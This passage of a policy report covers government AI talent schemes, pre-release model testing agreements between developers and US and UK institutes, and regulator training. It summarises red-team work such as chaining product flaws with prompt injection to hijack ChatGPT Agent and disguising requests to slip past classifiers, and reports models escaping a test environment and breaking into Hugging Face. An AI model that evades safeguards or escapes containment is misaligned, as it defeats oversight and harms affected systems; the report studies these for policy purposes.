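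The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024. The Tech Force has put about twice as many to work in its first 11 months, but it also recruits general software engineers, data analysts and project managers, so the comparison probably overstates how much AI expertise it has added. Its roughly 500 recruits replace about 3 percent of the more than 16,500 people the government has lost from information technology jobs since January 2025, according to FedScoop. The public-policy scholar Donald Moynihan told Nextgov/FCW that the government needed new technologists partly because the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had driven out talented ones.

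#### Software teams or oversight

LawAI also noted that the Tech Force seemed more concerned with replacing old computer systems than with the kind of work the testing institute does. The project types on its website included putting AI to use, developing applications, modernising data and delivering digital services, but not evaluating frontier models.

The jobs that have become public since then fit that description:

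- At OPM, recruits are to look for fraud in the health insurance of federal employees.
- The housing department wants its recruits for modernisation projects.
- War Force, the Pentagon's branch of the programme, aims to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data systems, according to Jamison (2026), in *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*. The Pentagon describes it as part of a plan to automate and improve government technology, as Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches 'War Force' campaign in push for software engineers*.
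- One Pentagon vacancy, OPM's *Mission Engineer*, asks for someone to simulate missiles, aircraft and sensors for up to $187,093 a year.
- In December 2026 OPM began looking for engineers to find weaknesses in federal systems and build defences that use AI.

None of these jobs involves overseeing an AI developer. Kupor's total of 500 doesn't separate people by task, so a few recruits may be testing models at the Commerce Department or working for a regulator. But many are unlikely to be doing so, given what agencies have asked for.

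The cybersecurity posts come closest to oversight. An engineer who defends federal networks against attackers who use AI will learn a good deal about what current models can do, but has no reason to examine an unreleased model or question a developer's safety report. The testing institute would learn from the defence work only if its staff talked regularly with the engineers doing it or if one of those engineers later moved to the institute.

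Sending a small share of recruits to oversight bodies would make a large difference, because those bodies are so small. The EU AI Office, for instance, had a team of 36 when enforcement began in August. If 5 percent of the Tech Force's recruits went to an American body of that size, it would gain 25 people, although young engineers would need training before they could judge a frontier developer's evidence. LawAI argues that adding evaluation work would also help the Tech Force recruit, because it offers national security experience that engineers can rarely get outside government.

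Kupor is in a good position to make that change because he also co-chairs the White House task force on "super intelligence", which is to recommend an AI policy to the president. He told Curi for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) that the group might divide AI regulation among several federal agencies. Each agency would then need people who understand frontier models, and Kupor runs the programme best placed to find them.

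#### What remains after two years

The Digital Corps was meant to lead young technologists into permanent federal jobs. The Tech Force doesn't particularly expect its recruits to stay, and the recruiting fair encourages them to leave. If most leave, agencies will have to replace them every two years and may keep little of what they learned.

LawAI proposed letting those who complete the programme apply for permanent posts without competing against the public, as former Peace Corps volunteers can. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill from November 2026 with a similar aim. The change would be cheap and would especially suit oversight, because a tester who has worked on several of a developer's models is hard to replace. It can't do much to retain the managers who are on leave, because they have jobs waiting for them.

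LawAI also suggested sending existing federal employees to the partner companies for a year or two. According to von Knebel, Singapore's programme for public-service leaders already places civil servants in private companies and company staff in government. An official who returns from a company is more likely to stay in public service than an engineer on leave, so the government keeps the knowledge for longer. But if the American testing institute sent an assessor to work for OpenAI and then asked her to judge its next model, this would almost certainly raise doubts about her independence.

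### Britain and Canada

Britain's Open-Source AI Fellowship is much smaller. Meta funded it with $1 million, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, runs it. Fellows spend 12 months with the Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that builds tools for civil servants. They publish their software for anyone to reuse.

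TechInformed reported that when the government announced the scheme in 2025, it planned to bring in AI engineers from other organisations, and that early ideas included faster planning approvals and AI that emergency services could run offline. The first cohort started in January 2026. According to the UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, some fellows are developing models that analyse images and videos to help councils decide which repairs to do first, and others are working on systems that keep sensitive data on secure networks for defence and national security teams.

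Although a company paid for the scheme, none of the five fellows the government named was a company engineer. Four came from universities (Surrey, York, Manchester and King's College London) and the fifth from the Turing Institute itself. All the projects the government described involve building software, and none involves oversight. At least one fellow has skills that a testing institute could use, since Frank Soboczenski of York specialises in trustworthy AI and in systems whose failure could endanger people. AISI belongs to the same department as the Incubator, so moving someone with those skills between them should be fairly easy.

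Meta has a commercial interest in the fellowship, since the fellows can build on freely available models such as Meta's Llama. If their tools spread through the civil service, officials will become used to Meta's technology. That could influence what the government uses, but it gives Meta no direct say in how Britain regulates AI. Publishing the tools makes the government less dependent on the fellows, because other engineers can maintain and change the software after the fellows leave.

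In the same announcement, the government said that Anthropic would help build and test an AI assistant for people looking for work. In this role Anthropic is a supplier rather than a company lending experts to regulators. The arrangement also didn't guarantee AISI access to Anthropic's models, as the release of Mythos 5.1 later showed. The government has brought in business leaders for similar work on public services. Tristan Thomas, formerly of the online bank Monzo, leads CustomerFirst, a team trying to cut telephone queues and paperwork, and Greg Jackson, the head of Octopus Energy, co-chairs it.

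Canada has renamed its staff-exchange programme, Interchange Canada, as the Build Canada Exchange, which aims to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into the public service. Von Knebel presents it as a notable example of governments borrowing expertise. It may be a good way to bring in people who can run large organisations, but the target reserves no places for AI specialists or for regulators. Fifty people spread across several fields and the whole federal government would probably include only a handful who knew frontier models well. A regulator that needed to repeat a company's evaluation would get more help from a working engineer than from an executive.

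### Fellowships that foundations pay for

Congress and federal agencies can also get specialists at little or no cost from nonprofit fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people who know about AI, biotechnology and similar subjects, trains them in how government works and helps them find a host. TechCongress does much the same for technologists who want to work for a member of Congress or a congressional committee. The host interviews candidates and supervises the one it chooses, and the fellowship pays that person with foundation money. This appeals to congressional offices, which have small budgets and rarely employ anyone with a technical background.

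Fellows may brief a senator before a hearing, comment on a draft bill or prepare questions for a company's executives. They don't test models, but they work alongside the politicians who decide what powers the testers will have. In that respect, the fellowships serve AI oversight more directly than the Tech Force does.

Their funding became controversial in October 2023. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Horizon fellows were working at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and for the House science and Senate commerce committees. Both committees have a direct part in writing AI law. The money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

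Critics said that the funder was using the fellows to draw Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Some added that licensing advanced models, a policy favoured by many people who worried about catastrophe, would protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. They also pointed out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

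Horizon replied that it didn't promote particular policies and played no part in the work fellows did for their hosts. Open Philanthropy said Horizon alone had selected, trained and placed the fellows, even in the early period when Open Philanthropy paid them directly.

These replies answer the accusation that a donor was instructing congressional staff, but they are less convincing about the choice of subjects. A foundation that pays for ten experts on catastrophic AI risk and none on discrimination will change what Congress hears about, even if every fellow gives honest and independent advice. However, Congress had few technical staff of its own, and an office that disliked a fellow's advice could ignore it or hire someone else. Bordelon showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it is much harder to show that a particular bill would have been different without them.

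Companies have paid for similar placements. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund six AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society with a long-running fellowship programme. These companies had a direct financial interest in the laws that the fellows' hosts were discussing. Foundations usually have weaker financial ties to the industry, though the difference is smaller when the donor also owns part of an AI company.

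## Agreements that let government testers examine unreleased models

AISI and CAISSI get access to unreleased models through testing agreements, under which the developer also makes its own engineers available to help. Nobody changes employer, so the agreements take much less paperwork than a staff loan. But the developer can decline, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the first American agreements as not legally binding.

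### What each side contributes

The fullest accounts of how the testing works are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025. They describe what each company gave the testers and what the testers found.

Developers give testers both the ordinary product and a "helpful-only" version with certain safeguards removed. Testers need the second version because refusals can hide a model's real abilities, as they did when OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra, and because developers add separate programs, called classifiers or monitors, that scan conversations and block harmful ones.

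| What testers received | From | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions with safeguards removed | Both companies | Measure what the model can do |
| Versions with only some safeguards on | Both companies | Find out which layer of protection fails |
| Safeguards still in development | Both companies | Find weaknesses before launch |
| Details of safeguard design and rules on prohibited content | Both companies | Choose where to attack |
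| Classifier scores | Anthropic | See how close an attack came to getting through |
| The monitor's written reasoning | OpenAI | See why it caught or missed an attack |
| Exemption from account bans | OpenAI | Carry on after the system flagged them |

Real attackers have none of these advantages. OpenAI points out that AISI found some failures that a malicious user without the same access and skill would have had much more trouble finding. A successful attack under these conditions proves that a weakness exists, but it is poor evidence of how soon a criminal would discover it.

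Governments contribute knowledge that companies can't easily buy. Anthropic cites cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and the study of how attackers are likely to behave. The clearest example is nuclear weapons, where so much of the knowledge is secret that a company would struggle to judge which questions are dangerous. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, on a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company already uses the classifier on Claude conversations and planned to share the approach with other frontier developers.

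In return for access, the company gets skilled testing and a list of faults to repair. The government learns what new models can do, sometimes months before the public. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the institute's aims as helping governments understand the risks of AI and helping developers make their systems more secure.

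The public gets much less. When the two companies described their work in 2025, AISI published a few paragraphs and referred readers to the companies' websites for details. The American institute did the same in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). People therefore learned about the flaws from the companies whose products had them. Both companies were fairly open, but nearly every flaw they described came with a repair or an improvement. Readers can't tell whether the testers also found problems that the companies couldn't fix or chose to leave alone.

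### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company promised the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks together, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

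The institute had AI specialists but needed people who knew about weapons, pathogens and hacking. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were:

- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks
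- ten national laboratories and the Department of Energy, which oversees them
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The taskforce's members lend experts and equipment, develop new tests and attack models together. An engineer who can get a model to answer a question about nuclear material usually can't judge whether the answer is correct or already in textbooks, but someone at a national laboratory can. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

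The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived the change of president and the institute's change of name. On 5 May 2026 the institute added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An official told Axios that the two earlier agreements were continuing under updated terms, so the institute had agreements with five developers (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information about threats. Officials from other agencies can take part in evaluations and give feedback through TRAINS.

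NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. The announcement doesn't break down the total, which may include tests of models already on sale. It also doesn't specify how thorough each evaluation was, and an evaluation can take an afternoon or several months.

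The purpose of the agreements has also narrowed. In 2024 the institute promised safety research on a range of risks, but the 2026 announcement is almost entirely about national security and international competition.

Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the three new agreements from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error page and later to the institute's site.

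### Flaws that government testers found

One of the best-documented discoveries concerned ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and browses websites on a person's behalf. Access before its July 2025 launch helped CAISI's staff understand how it worked, and they later attacked the released product. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with a trick that makes an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites the user was logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

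The attack required experience with both ordinary software security and AI, and OpenAI credits it to the institute's mix of specialists. Government testers made a real contribution here, but it is weaker evidence for testing before release, because the team found the flaws in a product that people were already using. Early access helped only indirectly, by giving the team a head start in understanding the system.

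In May 2025, before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, AISI staff began trying to get past the safeguards that stop people using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until both products were out. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change how it engineered the product, enforced its rules and trained its classifiers.

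By the end, defeating the whole system took sophisticated techniques, and an attacker would set off many alarms while developing the attack. An ordinary user would probably lose their account before succeeding. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. That is plausible after three months of attack and repair, but OpenAI gives no before-and-after success rates, and AISI's own statement doesn't include a rating of the result. OpenAI also counts more than 5,000 hours of work in three other or overlapping campaigns to test the same safeguards, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the government's testing.

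Testers from both institutes examined several versions of the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They disguised harmful requests in various ways to get them past the classifiers, and they built software that automatically improved its own attacks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses individually, but one attack exposed a more general fault, and the company rebuilt the structure of its safeguards. This is probably the best evidence that the agreements influence developers, since a redesign takes far more work than a patch.

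Both companies concluded that long collaborations achieve more than single tests. Testers who know a system well find subtler faults. Anthropic was in touch with the testers every day during critical periods. However, the US government's next plan for frontier models would give its testers at most 30 days.

### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It came after Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model so good at finding security holes in software that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

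1. Security agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
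4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen important systems, such as those of banks and hospitals.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. Several news reports treated them as the last 30 days before general release. A gap between the two releases could help the government, because partners may report problems while there is still time to act on them, but the order does not guarantee one.

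The order also rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models. An earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that the venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, had persuaded Trump to hold the order back and dropped his opposition once the limit fell to 30 days.

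The law firm Morgan Lewis thinks that taking part may bring companies credibility and access to government-approved customers. Its *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) also advises developers to check what officials may do with the information they receive and how long their access lasts. The executive order calls for protections for intellectual property and limits on disclosure.

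CAISI had already tested frontier models for almost two years, but this plan gave it only a minor part. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, and they must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent body. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the job CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) says CAISI has a role in the framework and reports plans to move three of its senior staff to the White House.

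### A framework that outsiders can't read

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details with developers. On 4 August the White House went over the resulting framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House didn't plan to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see it, and that companies that weren't invited didn't know what it contained.

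Axios expected the document to cover the conditions for government access, such as confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against untrustworthy insiders. It was unclear who could become a trusted partner or whether foreign governments would qualify. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, British testers at AISI could lose early access to American models under rules they aren't allowed to read.

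Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision to withhold the text "baffling". He objected to governing such an important technology with rules that were both secret and voluntary. Each feature makes the other worse, because companies don't have to follow the framework and outsiders can't see who has ignored it without knowing what it requires.

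The Federation of American Scientists objects on more technical grounds that the director of the NSA helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The tests would stay secret, but the NSA would no longer be the only body judging them. However, an extra review would take time, and a 30-day window leaves little to spare.

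### The halt to published evaluations

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. It could continue testing and share results with other agencies.

The Journal reported that the instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. These risks give officials a reasonable argument for secrecy. A detailed evaluation shows which dangerous tasks a model does well and which safeguards fail, so a criminal could use it to choose a model. A foreign government might work out what American agencies test for and, from that, what they know. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless.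 But the White House hasn't publicly made this argument in any detail. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential and that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology. But he thought published findings helped other researchers and the companies themselves, and that the institute's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". This modest request would still let officials remove anything dangerous from a report before publication.

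In practice, the halt didn't stop all testing. NIST's list of the institute's publications includes assessments of three Chinese models after the instruction: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The institute tested Kimi K3 with AISI and released the findings in July as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The list shows no assessment of an American frontier model in the same period.

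Even before June, the institute seems to have published very little about American models. The last such evaluation on the list is a joint test with AISI from when both bodies still had "safety" in their names. The institute had therefore never published most of its 40 or more evaluations, and the instruction mainly made an existing practice mandatory.

The security argument does not easily explain this difference in treatment. If describing a model's hacking abilities helps criminals, it should be at least as dangerous to describe those of Chinese models that anyone can download and run without a company watching. Officials could reply that criminals can already test a downloadable model, so they would learn little from a government report on it, whereas they might learn something new from a report on an unreleased American model. That distinction is fair before release but becomes less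 persuasive once millions of people are using the model.

The institute has reportedly also cut back what it publishes about Chinese models. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to the commerce secretary that recent evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration had asked for that coverage in its own AI plan. He also asked why officials had blocked the institute's reports and removed documents about the testing agreements.

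Jake Taylor, a physicist who helped set up the federal AI safety programme at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company, argues against secrecy on principle. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) compares AI tests with cryptography. Anyone can read the encryption methods that protect federal computers, and experts trust them because so many people have tried to break them. Taylor would like CAISI to publish a set of evaluations alongside the classified ones, starting with defence against biological threats, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material. Government buyers could then ask suppliers for results from these tests.

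Cryptography is a good precedent for publishing testing methods and overall results, but not for publishing the questions themselves or a working attack that the developer hasn't yet defended against. A good encryption method stays secure when everyone knows it because each user has a secret key. AI evaluations have no such key, and a public set of questions loses much of its value once developers start training on them. Taylor and the security agencies could probably agree to divide the material this way, which would give Budd most of what he asked for.

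### Where the agreements fall short

The most obvious weakness is that a developer can refuse, as the release of Mythos 5.1 showed. But American companies have less freedom to refuse their own government than the agreements suggest. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of the same model. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned officials of a way round the models' restrictions. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and within hours Anthropic announced that it had permission for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track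 new model release over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer".

None of this pressure came from the testing agreements. The pressure makes a company more likely to let testers in, because a refusal could anger officials who can close its markets. But it may also make the company more careful about what it shows them, since an engineer who fears an export ban will be less open than one who expects a bug report in return for full access.

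Developers have a lot of control over what testers see, because they decide which versions of a model to provide, which documents to hand over and when testing starts. Testers can ask for more, but they may not know what else exists. In his account of the American institute's early years, Taylor says he thinks its evaluators should have worked inside and alongside the companies, but the team had neither the money nor the access. He wants Congress to pay for such teams now. However, evaluators who work with a company's staff every day might find it harder to criticise the company.

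Thirty days is also a short time. It may be enough to run a set of standard tests, but AISI and OpenAI needed about three months to improve a single group of safeguards. The Brennan Center expects testers and developers to disagree about how serious a flaw is and how to fix it, and the fix also takes time. It's unclear what happens if the 30 days end before a flaw is fixed.

If the deadline for testing is tied to release, testers can also miss dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, and Taylor notes that Hugging Face had discovered and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A government team brought in shortly before launch would have been too late to prevent a similar accident. Taylor compares present practice with inspecting a computer chip only at the end of production, when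 the factory can learn that the chip is faulty but not which step went wrong. Chip makers instead measure at every step.

He is just as sceptical about leaving the work to the industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested that frontier developers fund a standards body to test the models they volunteer up to 30 days before release. It could pay specialists far better than CAISSI can, but it would have the same short deadline and would depend financially on the companies it was judging.

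Finally, a developer can ignore what the testers find. Neither AISI nor CAISI can delay a release, and the June order gives no official the final decision on whether a model is safe enough. Companies have repaired the flaws they've told the public about, but those repairs also protect their customers and reputation. A finding that a model was too dangerous to sell would be much more expensive to accept. In their accounts of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a launch that the testers' findings delayed. American evaluations are now unpublished, so if a company released a model against the testers' advice, its customers wouldn't know about the advice and the company might not have to explain itself to them.

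## Training regulators on the harms of frontier models

An accurate test result is of little use to a regulator who misreads it. Officials need to know how a frontier model could hurt people, what evidence of the harm would reach them and how far to trust that evidence. The answers vary widely. A bank supervisor sees real security incidents all year, but a laboratory inspector may never see a biological attack and has to judge the danger from experiments.

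| Harm | Evidence a regulator might see | Regulators most concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Breach notifications, network logs, tests on simulated networks | Data protection authorities; supervisors of banks, energy and telecoms |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Model test scores, studies of novices, suspicious orders for materials | Regulators of laboratories and dangerous substances; the EU AI Office |
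| Persuasion and fraud | Complaints, payment records, advertisements, experiments | Financial, consumer and media regulators; US state attorneys general |
| Agents acting against instructions | Logs of the agent's actions, company incident reports, disputed purchases | Consumer, financial and data protection regulators; the EU AI Office; state attorneys general |

### Cyberattacks

A model can help an attacker find a weak point in a network, write code to exploit it and move from one machine to the next. Some attackers now leave most of this work to the model. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers take software made for authorised security testing and run it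 with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one of these programs, Artex, in a breach at the European Commission in October.

When an attacker uses AI, the main question for a regulator is usually still whether the victim took reasonable care. The NCSC found that the attackers were using familiar weaknesses and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. But an AI agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, so companies may have less time to fix such mistakes. The agents also try everything, which makes their attacks easy to notice, so for now a regulator can fairly ask a company why its monitoring missed one.

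Training regulators on AI-enabled cyber attacks needs recent incident data. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

### Biological and chemical misuse

A model could help someone with little training to plan an attack, choose materials or work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. Help with failed procedures may matter most, because published instructions often leave out the practical knowledge experienced scientists have.

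Regulators depend on tests because there are few or no incidents to count. The simplest tests score a model's answers to expert questions. In more informative studies, two groups of novices attempt a laboratory task, one with the model and one with only the internet, and researchers compare how far they get. Officials should learn to ask which kind of test produced a result, because a model that answers questions well may still be of limited use to someone who lacks equipment, ingredients and practical skill. The UK government (2025) similarly notes that the findings in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* come from controlled tests, not from real-world use.

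The relevant knowledge is also split between organisations. In Britain the Health and Safety Executive oversees laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, so its inspectors know what a capable amateur would find difficult, but most have no reason to know how a developer tests a model. Staff at the EU AI Office know how models are tested, but most have no reason to know what the amateur would find difficult. A joint course would probably teach both groups more than separate courses would.

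### Persuasion and fraud

A fraudster using a model can hold thousands of conversations at once, in good English or any other major language, and adapt each one to the victim. Other AI tools can copy a relative's voice from a short recording. These tricks are old, but each attempt costs much less than it did when a person had to make the call.

Regulators mostly learn of fraud through complaints and payment records, which give a poor idea of how much of it involves AI because victims often can't tell. For political persuasion, the best evidence comes from experiments, including one that AISI researchers helped to publish in the journal *Science*. People talk to a chatbot, and researchers measure whether their opinions change. These experiments can show that a model is persuasive, but not how often voters have such conversations in ordinary life or whether they vote differently afterwards.

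Consumer law also covers what developers say about their products. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI for allegedly marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, as Zweifel-Keegan describes in *A view from DC*. To prove such a case, state lawyers have to compare advertisements with evaluation records, so they need to know what a thorough evaluation looks like.

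### Agents acting against instructions

AI agents sometimes pursue a task by means that nobody authorised. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general explained one cause in a letter to Congress. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal and penalises failure, and this can teach the model to take reckless steps. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), the letter cites the Hugging Face break-in and says that Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged similar incidents. The explanation is plausible and widely accepted as a general account, but an investigator would need the agent's logs and details of what its training rewarded to show that reinforcement learning caused a particular incident.

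Small differences in wording can lead a regulator to the wrong remedy. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which concerns the same break-in, states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, but the models had escaped from a test environment. A rule requiring better safeguards before public release would not have stopped them.

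Consumer cases will be less dramatic and much more common. Suppose an agent with access to someone's bank account spends £900 on flights its owner didn't want. The owner may have given a vague instruction, the agent may have misunderstood a clear one, or a malicious website may have hijacked the agent. The agent may also have disregarded a requirement to get permission. The bank statement looks the same in every case, but responsibility may fall on the owner, the developer or a criminal. A regulator can only tell these cases apart by examining the owner's instruction, the pages the agent visited and the steps it took.

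In Britain, such a case could involve all four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 they wrote jointly to companies offering personal AI agents, asking them to talk to regulators "early and openly". Some companies had, but others hadn't done so consistently. Other British regulators have been slower to respond to developments in AI, according to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*.

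### Who teaches regulators

In 2022 the British government's Office for AI commissioned *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* from the Alan Turing Institute, which looked at whether regulators wanted to coordinate, share knowledge and pool resources. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, summarises a Turing study that found most regulators badly unprepared. It distinguishes regulating AI from using AI to regulate, for instance to process applications faster.

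British funding for regulators' AI skills has often gone to the second purpose. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million for research and practical tools to "prepare and upskill" regulators, according to its *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. In *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean*, Thomas and Krook welcomed the money on behalf of the Turing but thought regulators would need considerably more. Greenberg's *UK Offers £2.7M to Regulators for AI Training and Adoption* reported that a later £2.7 million supported pilots of AI systems at bodies such as the energy regulator and the Civil Aviation Authority.

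The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from January, also lists a £3.6 million AI Capability Fund. According to DRCF (2025), the forum received £800,000 of that for an online library to help innovators understand the rules. The forum's regulators also teach one another in "deep-dive sessions", but DRCF describes these as a way to explore generative AI tools and use them well. An official who uses a chatbot every day will learn something about its mistakes, but not how to tell whether a developer has tested properly for dangerous abilities.

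AISI would be an obvious choice to train regulators. It has tested 30 frontier models, and its technical staff of more than 100 includes people who used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. These former employees know how developers work but no longer depend on them for a salary. A training budget as large as the whole AI Capability Fund would take 1.5 percent of the £240 million the government gave AISI in its 2025 spending review. However, AISI's website, which hosts *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), has sections for research, grants and a blog, and none for courses. Regulators can read AISI's published findings, but many would need help to interpret them.

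In the EU, Article 70 of the AI Act lists subjects that staff at national authorities must understand between them, including AI technology, cybersecurity, data protection and fundamental rights. Member states must review each year whether the authorities have the skills they need. Since 2023, UNESCO and the Dutch digital infrastructure regulator have used European Commission funding to collect examples of how authorities supervise AI and to train their staff. This preparation suits the national authorities' main job under the Act, which is to supervise AI in areas such as recruitment and education, but it is less useful for frontier models, which the AI Office oversees.

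Universities offer short courses too. Academics at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI have taught congressional staff at a three-day boot camp. Three days is enough to explain how a model works and why an evaluation can mislead, but hardly enough to practise on real reports. Congressional staff need less of that practice than regulators do, because they write laws and don't enforce them.

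#### The attorneys general and the companies

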